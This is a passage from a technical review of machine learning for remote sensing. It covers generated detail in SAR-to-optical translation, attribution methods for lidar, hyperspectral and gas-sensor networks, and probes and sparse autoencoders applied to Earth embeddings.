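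Paired radar and optical images are scarce for objects that move. You, Jia and Xu (2025), in *Unpaired Object-Level SAR-to-Optical Image Translation for Aircraft*, worked on planes, which appear in SAR as scattered bright clusters without a clear outline. They trained their model on radar images and photographs matched by aircraft type and heading. In use, a detector estimates the type and heading from the radar image, and the generator adds the outline and surface texture. If the detector gets the type wrong, the result could be a sharp picture of the wrong aircraft.

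### Many scenes fit one radar image

Radar does not measure visible colour. Two roofs with the same shape and material, one painted red and the other blue, return practically the same echo. The generator still has to colour them, and it can base its choice only on which colours were common in similar places in its training data.

Suppose 60% of the training fields with a certain radar echo were green crops, with a red-channel value of 0.1, and 40% were bare soil, with a value of 0.4. A generator trained only to minimise squared error would give all of them the average, 0.22, which matches neither. With the absolute error that Pix2Pix uses, the best value is the median, 0.1, so every such field would look green, including the bare ones. The discriminator discourages muddy averages because they are easy to recognise as generated, but it also rewards the generator for a realistic picture of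 a crop when the field is bare.

Espinosa, Gmelich Meijling and colleagues (2026) built COP-GEN, a diffusion model that generates many possible satellite images of a place. They compared its output with 16 nearly cloud-free images of each of 489 places, taken between 2018 and 2025. Given only maps of terrain height and land cover, COP-GEN generated a range of images that included 90% of the real ones. The range from TerraMind, an earlier model whose outputs varied little, included 2.8%. However, COP-GEN's range was often too wide. Only 29% of its images fell within the range of the real ones, compared with 48% for TerraMind.

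That test used no radar, but Espinosa and colleagues also added inputs one at a time. The range of outputs narrowed when they added radar, and narrowed further when they added the date, the location and finally a closely related optical image. Radar therefore ruled out some scenes but left more than one possible.

A false-colour display does not have this problem, because software calculates each colour from the readings at that spot by a fixed rule. It can still hide a difference, as it did with the two brown surfaces. Bright red in the usual vegetation display means strong reflection in near infrared, whereas green in a generated picture means that places with similar echoes were often green in the training data. The place in the picture may not be green.

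Infrared images are easier to translate than radar images in one respect. A thermal camera forms its image through a lens, so the image has no layover and its shapes largely match those in a photograph. But the camera records emitted heat, not colour. *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025) describes earlier systems that generate visible-light pictures from thermal ones to supply the missing colour and fine structure. According to the paper, object detectors that use these pictures remain sensitive to translation errors.

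Translating camera images into infrared is uncertain too. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), some methods made roads look relatively hot, while others made them look relatively cold. Even with a single method, changing the random starting noise left the layout intact but altered the thermal appearance.

*Enabling 24-hour Agricultural Robotics* (2026) deals with missing information by leaving it out of the training loss. Its network turns daytime colour photographs of farms into night-time near-infrared images, and part of its training involves converting images back. A night image may record almost nothing beyond the lit area in front of the robot, so the loss ignores errors outside that area. This avoids training the network to fill in a distant background that the night image does not contain.

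### Two attempts to limit invented detail

Sarkar and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and select among its outputs. Their software makes five versions of the picture, either by randomly switching off parts of the network or, with diffusion, by changing the starting noise. It scores each version as S = C − 5H, where C is the correlation between edge strength in the picture and edge strength in the radar image, and H is the share of the picture's edge strength that lies where the radar image is flat. The software keeps the version with the highest score.

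It then separates that version into a blurred picture and the fine detail that the blurring removed. At each point, it restores a fraction of the detail equal to 1/(1 + exp(−5(g − 0.1))), where g is the strength of the radar edge there. When g is 0.5, it restores 88% of the detail. Where the radar image is completely flat, g is zero and it still restores 38%, so detail that no radar edge supports is weakened but not removed.

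The gains were small. On 500 test images, the share of edges in the Pix2Pix pictures that matched the real photograph rose from 26.7% to 26.8%. The share of real edges that the pictures reproduced fell from 30.4% to 29.4%, because some real boundaries have only faint edges in the radar image. Both measures are strict, since they count an edge one pixel out of place as wrong. Sarkar and colleagues also report that overall accuracy improved by 0.06 decibels, which lowers the typical pixel error from about 27.0% to 26.9% of the full brightness range.

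Choosing among the five Pix2Pix versions made almost no difference because they were nearly identical. All five had large errors, so agreement between versions should not be taken as a sign of accuracy. COP-GEN's versions differed more, and the method improved COP-GEN's accuracy by 0.33 decibels on 200 winter images, mostly through the choice of version. The filter does not change the blurred picture, so a large field of the wrong colour stays that colour.

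Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, change the training instead. Their diffusion network estimates a confidence c for each pixel as well as the noise. In slightly simplified form, the loss for a pixel with error e is

½ce² − λ log c

where λ is a fixed weight. The network can reduce the penalty for an error by lowering c, but the second term makes low confidence costly. The loss is smallest when c = 2λ/e², so if the expected error doubles, the best confidence falls to a quarter. Where speckle makes the radar image ambiguous, the network is under less pressure to reproduce every detail of the photograph.

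OSCAR also has a network that recognises types of land cover in the radar image and includes up to two of them in a text prompt for the generator. This gives the generator more information about the scene, though a wrong label could affect the whole picture.

Lee and colleagues tested OSCAR on European and worldwide image pairs. The Fréchet inception distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. OSCAR scored 56.3 on the European images, compared with 83.5 for the best earlier method, and 34.7 on the worldwide ones, compared with 69.7. Structural similarity, which compares each generated picture with the photograph of the same place, rose from 0.255 to 0.363 on the worldwide images but only from 0.354 to 0.356 on the European ones. The European pictures as a group therefore resembled real photographs much more than before, but each one matched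 the photograph of its own place hardly any better.

It is unclear how much the confidence estimate contributed, because the team tested the system without each of several other parts but never without that one. The estimate could still be useful to viewers. *Electrooptical Image Synthesis from SAR Imagery Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) pointed out that people using translated images had no measure of how far to trust them. Lee and colleagues showed some confidence maps but did not test whether low confidence marks where a picture is wrong.

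### Whether experts can spot a generated image

In *HuiYanEarth-SAR*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell generated synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images from real ones. Their model generates a SAR image of any place from its coordinates, which it uses to look up a numerical summary of the local terrain, land cover and climate. Each of 24 participants judged 12 images. Half were meant to come from the model, a quarter from general-purpose image generators and a quarter from a real radar.

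The two expert interpreters among the participants mistook about 35% of the model's images for real ones, compared with about 15% of the images from the other generators. They also judged 33% of the real images to be generated. These percentages come from very few images. If the experts' images followed the planned mix, they saw 12 of the model's images and six real ones between them, so they misjudged about four of the model's images and two of the real ones.

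The experiment tests whether generated radar images look real, not whether people understand them. An expert might mistake a generated image of a harbour for a real one and still identify every pier. A realistic image can also be out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on fixed yearly summaries and cannot follow rapid changes such as a flood. It could produce a convincing image of dry fields in a valley that was under water.

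### How an invented detail could reach a user

*GeoNLI* (Gandhe, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about satellite images in ordinary language. It checks whether each image comes from radar and, if so, uses a diffusion model to turn it into an optical picture.

The check itself could introduce errors. It labels an image as radar if any one of several conditions holds. One is that the red, green and blue channels are nearly equal, which is true of any black-and-white aerial photograph. Another is that the standard deviation of the brightness is more than about 35% of the average, which may well be true of an ordinary photograph with deep shadows. Because meeting one condition is enough, each extra condition can only make such mistakes more likely, although Gandhe and colleagues argue that having several makes them very unlikely.

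Even a correctly labelled radar image could lead to a false answer. Suppose it shows a dark, narrow strip between two fields, which might be a smooth road or a still canal. The generator has to give the strip a colour and makes it a grey road. *GeoNLI* does not specify which image the question-answering model then receives. If it receives the generated one, it could answer that a road lies between the fields. Any error would come from the generated image, because the model would have described that image correctly. The user would probably assume that the satellite had observed a road, although the radar had detected only a smooth strip.

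The safeguards described so far might not catch this. SAR-TopoGuard's filter would keep the road because the strip has real edges in the radar image. A heatmap over the generated picture might faithfully show that the question-answering model relied on the road, but it would not show that the translation introduced the road.

Gandhe and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy on one set of questions about satellite images, but no test of the radar translation. They did find that another part of the system, an image generator that draws a red box around whatever the user asks for, sometimes added the requested object to the picture when it could not find one. Taking a vote among seven methods suppressed such errors. Voting can work when the other methods use the original image, but if all seven received the same translated picture, they might all detect a road that the translation had invented.

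## Tracing an output to points, wavelengths and gas signals

Attribution methods score each part of a network's input, such as a lidar point, a band in a spectrum or one moment in a gas sensor's curve, by how much it contributed to one output. The scores indicate which measurements the network used, which a recoloured or generated picture of the sensor data does not show. Researchers developed most of these methods for photographs. The formulas also work on other data, but they compare the real input with one in which something is missing, and it is often unclear how to represent a missing lidar point or wavelength.

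### Three formulas

The simplest attribution is a perturbation score. Software removes part i of the input x, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

D_i = F(x) − F(x without i)

where F is the model's score for its answer. This works on any model, but it can overlook parts that duplicate each other. Take the earlier radar model, which scores 0.95 if it detects either a torso or moving legs, and suppose it scores 0 with neither. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

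The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with duplicates by trying every combination of parts. For an input with p parts, the value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are known. φ_i is the average change in the output when part i is added, if the parts are added one at a time in random order. In the radar example, the torso adds 0.95 to the output if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its value is 0.475. The legs have the same value. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with every part known and the output with none known.

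An exact calculation is rarely possible, because a spectrum with 103 bands has about 10³¹ subsets. Software usually samples a small number of them.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, starts from a reference input x′ that stands for "nothing measured" and changes it gradually into the real input. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output responds to a small change in part i. The attribution is

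IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The integral is the average gradient along the path from x′ to x. For example, suppose a gas alarm's score is five times the sensor's reading, up to a maximum of 1, and the reading is 0.30. The score has already reached its maximum, so the gradient at 0.30 is zero, even though the score depends entirely on the sensor. Along the path from 0 to 0.30, the gradient is 5 for the first two-thirds and 0 for the rest, so the average is 3.33. Multiplying that by 0.30 gives an attribution of 1, the whole score. With several inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

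### How the reference input changes the result

For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a reference as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero. With spectra, even a very simple model can have several reasonable references that lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a model scores vegetation as near infrared minus red. A leaf that reflects 0.5 in near infrared and 0.1 in red scores 0.4. Measured against a reference of zero in both bands, near infrared contributes +0.5 and red contributes −0.1. Measured against an average surface that reflects 0.3 in both, each band contributes +0.2. Changing the reference turns the red band from evidence against vegetation into evidence for it, although the leaf and the model are the same.

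Both answers are correct. The leaf's slight red reflection lowers its score compared with a surface that reflects nothing, but raises it compared with an average surface, which reflects more red. All three formulas agree on a model this simple if they use the same reference, so changing the formula would not resolve the difference. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a geoscience paper, argues that attribution is an ill-defined task until someone chooses the reference.

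Some methods have no stated reference but still imply one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of multiplying each input by its gradient, which implies a comparison with zero. Zero means normal conditions if the data are standardised departures from the average climate, but a perfectly black surface if they are reflectances.

Setting a single narrow band to zero also creates a spectrum that few real materials could have. A healthy leaf would appear to reflect about 45% of the light at one near-infrared wavelength, none 5 nanometres further on, and 45% again after that. The network's output may change because of this notch rather than the loss of information. Replacing the band with its average over the training data, instead of zero, makes the notch shallower, but the average of grass, asphalt and painted metal may not resemble any real material either.

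Zero has a clearer meaning for an electronic nose, where it usually stands for clean air. But it makes sense only for a whole curve, because a single zero in the middle would mean that the gas disappeared and returned faster than the sensor could recover.

### Removing points from a lidar scan

Setting a lidar point's coordinates to zero moves the point to the sensor's position instead of removing it, which makes integrated gradients awkward to use. With a reference of zeros, the point at (18.2, −8.3, 0.9, 0.12) on the person by the road would be at (9.1, −4.15, 0.45, 0.06) halfway along the path from the reference to the input. Every other point would move in the same way, so the network would receive a half-size person at half the distance, with half the reflection strength.

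In *XC*, Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022) applied integrated gradients to a grid that the detector computes from the points. The grid's cells have fixed positions, so the attributions show which patches of the scene mattered but not which points. They then measured how much of the attribution fell inside each detected object's box, to see whether this could separate real objects from false detections.

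Each measure's score is the chance that a randomly chosen real object would rank above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On KITTI, a public collection of street scenes, the best measure based on integrated gradients scored 0.869, and the best based on plain gradients scored 0.908. Counting the lidar points in the box scored 0.720. The attributions therefore contained information about errors, but the detector's own confidence did better, at 0.971. For pedestrians, combining the two worked better than either alone.

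Deleting points is often simpler, because many networks accept a point cloud of any length. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, make 3,000 thinned copies of a scan and run the detector on each. Their software, OccAM, divides the space into boxes 20 centimetres wide and keeps or deletes all the points in a box together. It rotates and shifts the boxes for every copy, so that the same points do not always disappear together. A point's score is

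ψ_j = the average of S over the copies that contain point j

where S measures how well the detector still finds the object. S is zero unless the detector reports an overlapping object of the same class. Otherwise, it is the detector's confidence multiplied by three numbers for the accuracy of the position, size and heading. If the confidence is 0.9 and these numbers are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, S is about 0.58. A point that makes no difference does not score zero but gets roughly the average S of all the copies, so only departures from that average are informative.

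OccAM keeps about 15% of the boxes at 25 metres, a smaller share closer in and a larger share farther out, because a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many boxes as one 50 metres away. If it kept the same share everywhere, the detector might find nearby cars in almost every copy and distant ones in almost none, and neither result would show which points mattered. Schinagl and colleagues argue that deleting neighbouring points together is realistic, because real objects often block part of one another. But the scores measure how the detector behaves when most of the scan is missing, which may differ from how it behaves on the full scan.

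For a detector called PointPillars, the most important points on cars included those on licence plates, roof rails and the pillars beside the windows. On pedestrians, they were on the head and shoulders. OccAM also helped to explain why the detector had reported a rubbish container and a trailer as cars. The container's upper rear edge apparently resembled a roof rail, and the trailer had a licence plate. Licence plates reflect laser light strongly. When Schinagl and colleagues trained PointPillars without data on reflection strength, the important points shifted towards the edges of the car, which supports the idea that the detector had been using the plates' brightness.

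The team also deleted every point inside the detected boxes, and the detector still reported some of the cars. OccAM traced these detections to distinctive gaps in the points on the surrounding ground. A car blocks the laser beams that would otherwise reach the road behind it, and deleting the car's points does not fill that gap. To remove all trace of the car, the software would also have to add points for the missing road.

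### Moving points and labelling every point

Some methods move unwanted points instead of deleting them, which keeps the total number the same. An earlier method moved them to the object's centre, on the assumption that points there had little influence. Schinagl and colleagues counter that real scans can contain useful points inside an object, such as a driver visible through a side window. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, found a problem even with computer models of single objects, because moving a chair's seat and backrest to the centre forms a new clump of points between the legs.

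Their method divides an object into familiar parts, such as wings or wheels, and moves all the points of one part onto a single randomly chosen point in the rest of the object. It scores the part by how much this changes the network's output. When they moved the points of an aeroplane's wings, the output was the same whichever point they moved them to.

This is because their network, PointNet, keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points, so extra copies of an existing point cannot change the result. Moving points in this way is therefore equivalent to deleting them, which is what Tan and Kotthaus (2021) did in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*. A network that averages over the points might react to the copies, so the method would need checking before use on other designs.

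Mulawade and colleagues compared eight aeroplanes. The wings scored highest on the four with two engines, but the fuselage scored highest on the four with four engines. They suggest that the extra engines, which stayed in place when the wings were removed, still indicated where the wings had been. If so, the wings' low score on these aeroplanes reflects the same problem as with the torso and legs, and doesn't mean that the network ignored the wings.

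The result also depends on how the software divides an object. When Mulawade and colleagues used automatic clusters instead of familiar parts, the top of a chair mattered most with three clusters, but a corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg mattered most with 12. Familiar parts are more consistent and easier to read, but they limit what people can learn from the explanation. With only wheels, doors and roof to look at, people could not have learned that a detector was using the licence plate or a gap in the ground. The networks that found the parts were also only 65 to 80% accurate.

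Other networks label every point in a scan as road, car, vegetation and so on. For these, Kuriyal and Kumar (2024), in *Towards Explainable LiDAR Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation via Gradient Based Target Localization*, developed pGS-CAM. The user chooses some points and a class, such as car, and the software adds up the network's scores for that class at those points. It then calculates the gradient of this total for each channel k in one of the network's layers and sums the gradients over the layer's points to get a weight G_k. The heat at point j is

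H_j = max(0, Σ_k G_k A_jk)

where A_jk is the value of channel k at that point. Finally, the software rescales the results to run from 0 to 1.

The user can repeat this for every layer. In the network RandLA-Net, the heat for the class "car" lay along edges in the first layer and on the road and surrounding terrain in the next three. It began to concentrate on the cars around the fifth. In another network, KPConv, this happened by the third layer, but Kuriyal and Kumar used different scans there, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

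They tested the maps by deleting points. Deleting the hottest points reduced the overlap between predicted and actual car points by an average of 1.36, apparently in percentage points, whereas deleting the coolest reduced it by 0.15. The ranking was therefore informative, but the effect was small, and in some scans the network still identified cars after losing 5,000 points. The rescaling can hide how small the effect is, because the hottest point always gets a 1 even if it hardly affects the output.

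### Bands that always agree

It is hard to divide credit for a model's output between neighbouring bands that duplicate each other. Suppose bands A and B always agree in the data, both equal 1 in a particular pixel, the reference is 0, and the model's output is the value of A. Each band's Shapley value then depends on how the software calculates the output when only one band's value is given.

The method can intervene, keeping the known band and setting the other to its reference value. Or it can condition on the data, working out the output for real pixels where the known band has that value. In the data, band A is always 1 when band B is 1, so if B is known to be 1, conditioning gives an output of 1.

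| Bands known | Output by intervention | Output conditioned on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

By intervention, A adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, and B adds nothing. Their Shapley values are 1 and 0. With conditioning, whichever band arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2. (If half of all pixels had the value 1 and the software used averages over the data in place of the reference, the values would be 1/2 and 0 by intervention, and 1/4 each by conditioning.)

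Intervention shows how the model's output would change if one band alone changed. An engineer could use it to check what would happen if the detector for band B had failed, and would find that the output stays the same. Conditioning measures how much a band reveals about the output. Someone could predict the output perfectly from B alone, even though the model never uses B.

Researchers have disagreed about which to prefer. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for intervention, because attribution is a question about causes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Aas, Jullum and Løland for the opposite view in risk management. They object that intervention tests the model on inputs that never occur, such as the example's pixel with A at 0 and B at 1, and can give implausibly large attributions to closely related inputs. *True to the Model or True to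 the Data?* (2020) holds that both approaches are meaningful in the right context.

In this example, intervention is better than conditioning for explaining what a network computes. A model that used only B, or the average of A and B, would give the same outputs on all real data as the model that uses only A. Conditioning would therefore assign A and B values of 1/2 each in all three models. Intervention would assign them 1 and 0 in the model that uses only A, 0 and 1 in the model that uses only B, and 1/2 each in the model that averages them. This difference would matter as soon as one detector aged faster than the other, because the models' outputs would then diverge.

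Conditioning can still reveal something useful about the data, because crediting an unused input can help expose a proxy, an input that stands in for something the model should not use (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that intervenes only with plausible inputs. In the example, however, A equals B in every plausible pixel, so this compromise would leave no test that could separate them.

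Conditioning also makes rankings of single bands misleading. Suppose ten neighbouring bands record the same chlorophyll signal and split a total Shapley value of 0.6 equally, while an unrelated band has a value of 0.1. Each chlorophyll band gets 0.06, so the unrelated band ranks first, although the chlorophyll signal contributes six times as much. Shapley values can be added, so reporting a total for each group of related bands avoids this problem.

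### Choosing bands by their attributions

Haidar and Oramas used attributions to decide which bands a network could do without (*Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, 2025). They trained two networks on each of two public images, one of the University of Pavia with 103 bands and one of farmland at Salinas with 204. They then ranked the bands using three methods. The first passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The second estimates Shapley values from 30 random subsets of bands. The third hides about half the bands at random 5,000 times, much as OccAM hides points.

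To test the rankings, Haidar and Oramas deleted the bands 20% at a time, starting with the most important, by replacing them with their averages in the training data. They also ran an insertion test, which set every band to zero and then restored them in the same order. The network's confidence fell during deletion and rose during insertion, as it should if the rankings are informative.

In the deletion test, however, confidence never reached zero and partly recovered after the last bands were removed. Haidar and Oramas attribute this to the averages that replaced the bands, which are closer than zeros to the network's training data. By the end of the test, every pixel has the same average spectrum, so the remaining confidence depends on how the network classifies that spectrum. The insertion test starts from a perfectly black surface, so the two tests don't measure importance against the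 same reference.

They then trained new networks on the 30 most influential bands. The table gives the accuracy with all the bands and the range across the three methods.

| Network and image | All bands | Best 30 bands |
|---|---|---|
| TRI-CNN, Pavia | 91.9% | 91.2–91.7% |
| TRI-CNN, Salinas | 99.9% | 99.8–99.9% |
| HSI-CNN, Pavia | 95.3% | 92.9–93.0% |
| HSI-CNN, Salinas | 97.3% | 94.8–95.9% |

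TRI-CNN lost almost nothing, but HSI-CNN lost between 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points, although the paper's summary describes the reduced networks as matching or exceeding the originals. The results show that 30 bands contain most of the information needed for the task. They are weaker evidence that the original networks relied on those bands, because the reduced networks learned from scratch. Haidar and Oramas did not compare their selection with 30 evenly spaced bands, which might have done nearly as well because neighbouring bands are similar.

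*Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to look for weaknesses in a model that won the HYPERVIEW competition. The model estimated the phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity of soil from images taken by aircraft, and it inspired the model on the satellite Intuition-1. The designers of the winning model calculated 1,200 features from the 150 bands, such as how steeply the spectrum rises or falls, and gave it those features instead of the bands themselves.

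The Shapley values suggested that less than 1% of the features contributed most to the model's predictions. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore trained a model on just three of the 1,200 features. Its average error was 1 to 4% higher than the full model's, depending on the soil property. In all four versions of the winning model they tested, keeping 1% of the features or fewer raised the error by at most 5%.

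This supports the attributions, but the result may reflect the winning model's weakness as much as the importance of the three features. About 90% of its predictions fell within a narrow range, and it did badly on soils with unusual values. A model whose predictions vary so little is easy to match. The Shapley values also suggested that it had memorised some unusual samples, but they could not explain individual errors, because the same features ranked highest whether a prediction was too high, too low or almost correct.

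### Tracing gas signals through time

In an electronic nose, an attribution can identify both a sensor and a moment. In *Harnessing Explainable AI to Explore Structure−Activity Relationships in Artificial Olfaction*, Fukui, Minami and colleagues (2025) measured the vapours of 94 pure solvents with 14 sensor channels. Each channel has a coating that expands as it takes up molecules, and the resulting stress produces a signal. The team exposed the sensors to each vapour at three concentrations, each time for 30 seconds followed by a 90-second nitrogen flush.

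The network received a reading every three seconds, which gave a grid of 40 time points by 14 channels for each concentration. The resulting input resembles a small image with three colour channels, so the team could use Score-CAM, a method designed for images. Score-CAM takes 16 maps from the network's last convolutional layer, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the input by it. It then runs the network on each masked input and combines the maps, weighting each by the score its masked input produced.

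Dimming moves the signal towards zero, which Fukui and colleagues had set as the value at the start of each measurement. It therefore implicitly compares the signal with that of a sensor not yet exposed to the vapour. However, dimming a few seconds of a curve creates a brief dip that a real vapour would be unlikely to produce.

The network placed 83.0% of the solvents in the correct one of nine chemical categories and correctly determined whether a molecule contained oxygen 88.3% of the time. For alcohols, the important readings came while the coatings were taking up vapour, which fits the speed at which alcohols enter them. For esters, the network relied mainly on one channel. A coating of poly(4-methylstyrene) was especially important for detecting whether a molecule contained a ring of atoms. That coating contains aromatic rings, which attract the rings in molecules such as benzene.

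Channels 2, 3 and 4 were important throughout. The order of channels in the grid is arbitrary, so a method designed for images might have spread importance from one to the next only because they were adjacent. Fukui and colleagues also trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which does not depend on the order. It ranked the same three channels highly for the nine categories, so the pattern probably reflects the sensors rather than their arrangement. But the random forest is a different model, so its results cannot confirm the timing or the details of the network's maps.

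The network wrongly classified both nitriles in the collection, acetonitrile and benzonitrile, as containing oxygen. Nitriles contain nitrogen instead, but they are highly polar, like many oxygen compounds. The network had probably learned to recognise something like polarity, so "contains oxygen" was only an approximate label for what it detected.

*Explainable Deep Learning Analysis of Signal Dynamics in QCM-Based Electronic Nose* (Leon Ugalde, 2026) compares attributions more directly with the physics of adsorption, in which gas molecules settle on a surface. The sensors were quartz crystals, which vibrate more slowly as molecules add to their mass. The data were 1,200 samples from five species of bacteria at six concentrations, and the network identified the species with 99.58% accuracy.

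Integrated gradients indicated that the network identified species mainly from the steady phase, when the signal had levelled off, and from desorption, when the molecules were leaving the sensor. Positive attributions lay mostly in the desorption phase for low concentrations and in the steady phase for high ones. Leon Ugalde considers this consistent with the physics, because more gas puts more mass on the crystal, and concludes that the network did not rely only on signal strength.

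The match with physics does not fully establish that conclusion, because the steady phase is also when the strength of the signal is easiest to read. A network that used little besides signal strength could produce the same pattern for high concentrations. Retesting the network with every curve scaled to the same height would distinguish the two possibilities. The choice of reference also matters. Leon Ugalde standardised the signals, so a value of zero generally means an average response instead of clean air.

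### Agreement with known physics as a check

Comparing attributions with physics can reveal that a network depends on something it should not need. *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, by Dabo, Linardi and Paris, gives an example using the Pavia and Salinas images. Networks for such images often receive a small square of pixels and classify the central one. Researchers commonly assign pixels to training and testing at random, so the squares in the two sets overlap.

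When Dabo and colleagues completely separated the training and test areas, the accuracy of five networks fell from 99–100% to 63–70% on Pavia and 82–86% on Salinas. Setting the central pixel to zero hardly affected the confidence of the networks trained on randomly chosen pixels, but it lowered the confidence of those trained on a separate area. The networks with near-perfect accuracy had therefore been relying on the surrounding pixels. Haidar and Oramas also cut overlapping squares from these two images, so their accuracy figures may be inflated.

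The expectation that the central pixel should matter was specific enough that results could contradict it, but many comparisons with physics are much looser. Haidar and Oramas report that all three methods chose bands for Pavia between 430 and 840 nanometres, a range that includes chlorophyll's absorption of red light and the sharp rise in reflectance just beyond it. But the Pavia sensor only covers 430 to 860 nanometres, so almost any selection would have fallen within that range. The methods also disagreed within it, with their choices for TRI-CNN peaking at about 550, 700 and 730 nanometres.

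Experts can also find a physical reason for many different patterns after seeing them. Fukui and colleagues link the flushing phase's importance for acids to the way acids cling to the coatings. Their average map for acids also highlights a moment at about 25 seconds, before the flushing began, which fast uptake could have explained just as well. The comparison would be more convincing if the experts had written down beforehand which channels and moments they expected to matter, and which would count against their explanation.

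People who rely on their expectations can also easily reject a correct explanation. The detector still reported a car after the software had deleted every point on it, so the evidence had to come from elsewhere in the scan. An engineer who looked at OccAM's map of the emptied box might still have dismissed the highlighted ground as noise, because no part of a car is there.

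## Matching a model's internal features to physical quantities

Attribution can show that a network relied on a licence plate or on one phase of a gas signal, but not what the numbers in its embedding represent. To relate an embedding to the physical world, researchers can train a probe to test for a quantity they chose in advance, or use a sparse autoencoder to split the embedding into parts and then try to identify each one.

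Much of the recent work uses Earth embeddings, which summarise a year of satellite observations of a place. Google's AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers a year for each 10-metre square of land, and a rival product, Tessera, provides 128. Both draw on optical and radar measurements. People download the numbers instead of the images and use them to map crops or forests, but none of the numbers is labelled.

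### Probes

A probe is a simple predictor trained on a finished embedding. If e is the embedding, a linear probe estimates a quantity such as tree height as

ŷ = w·e + b

A linear probe estimates a physical quantity, such as height, by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on places where the height is known and leaves the embedding unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pixel burned, the software converts the sum ŷ into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−ŷ)). If the probe also does well on places it was not trained on, the embedding contains information about the quantity. Researchers keep probes simple because a large network might compute the answer itself, which would reveal little about how the embedding is organised.

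A successful probe may have found something that only correlates with the quantity. High ground often has snow, so a probe for elevation could rely on snow and fail in a warm mountain range. Success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe might use the people counter's 32 numbers to recover people's average distance from the radar, even if the counter's last layer ignored distance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, says that in language models, too, a useful predictor need not identify a variable that the model uses.

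### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe to find only the quantities they thought to test for. Inspecting the embedding one number at a time avoids that limit but gives confusing results. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, looked at number 47 in the Tessera embeddings of an area in Iowa. Of the 2% of pixels with the lowest values, 93% were corn, and of the 2% with the highest values, 68% were developed land. No physical quantity has corn at one extreme and developed land at the other, so the number has no single meaning.

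A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It has an encoder, which produces the list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the embedding from it:

z = S(W₁e + b₁)

ê = W₂z + b₂

loss = |e − ê|²

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and S sets all but the largest entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the result to the total. Training reduces the loss, the squared difference between the embedding and its reconstruction.

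Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the embedding (3, 4), an encoder that measures how far the embedding extends along each direction gives 3, 4 and 5. If S keeps only the largest, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4). For the embedding (3, 0), the encoder gives 3, 0 and 1.8, so S keeps the first feature instead of the third. A long list of features can therefore separate patterns that, like these two, share a number in the original embedding.

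The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few active features. It has no term for corn, water or any other physical thing, so people have to find out afterwards what each feature corresponds to, if anything.

### Why a pixel is harder to interpret than a sentence

With text, much of this work can be automated. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Position*. A language model compares passages that activate a feature strongly with passages that don't, and suggests a concept that the first group shares, such as the Byzantine Empire. It then marks which new passages contain that concept, and the suggestion scores well if the marks match the feature's activations.

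The meaning of a satellite pixel has to come from maps of what is on the ground, because there is no text to read. These maps disagree with one another, may be several years older than the satellite data, and show only what somebody decided to map.

Another problem is that nearby places tend to be alike. A feature that only marked the Amazon basin would match maps of rainforest, wet climates and certain tropical soils, and any of the three could be mistaken for what the feature represents.

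### Features in AlphaEarth and Tessera

The most careful test of sparse autoencoders on such data is *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026). They trained on 100,000 patches of land from around the world, each 640 metres on a side, and tested on about as many others. Their main autoencoders had 1,024 features, with about 16 active at each pixel.

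They compared several designs. BatchTopK keeps an average of 16 features per pixel, so a complicated pixel can have more than a plain one. Matryoshka adds a second loss term that trains the first 205 features to rebuild the embedding without the rest. This encourages those features to capture broad patterns and the others to capture finer ones.

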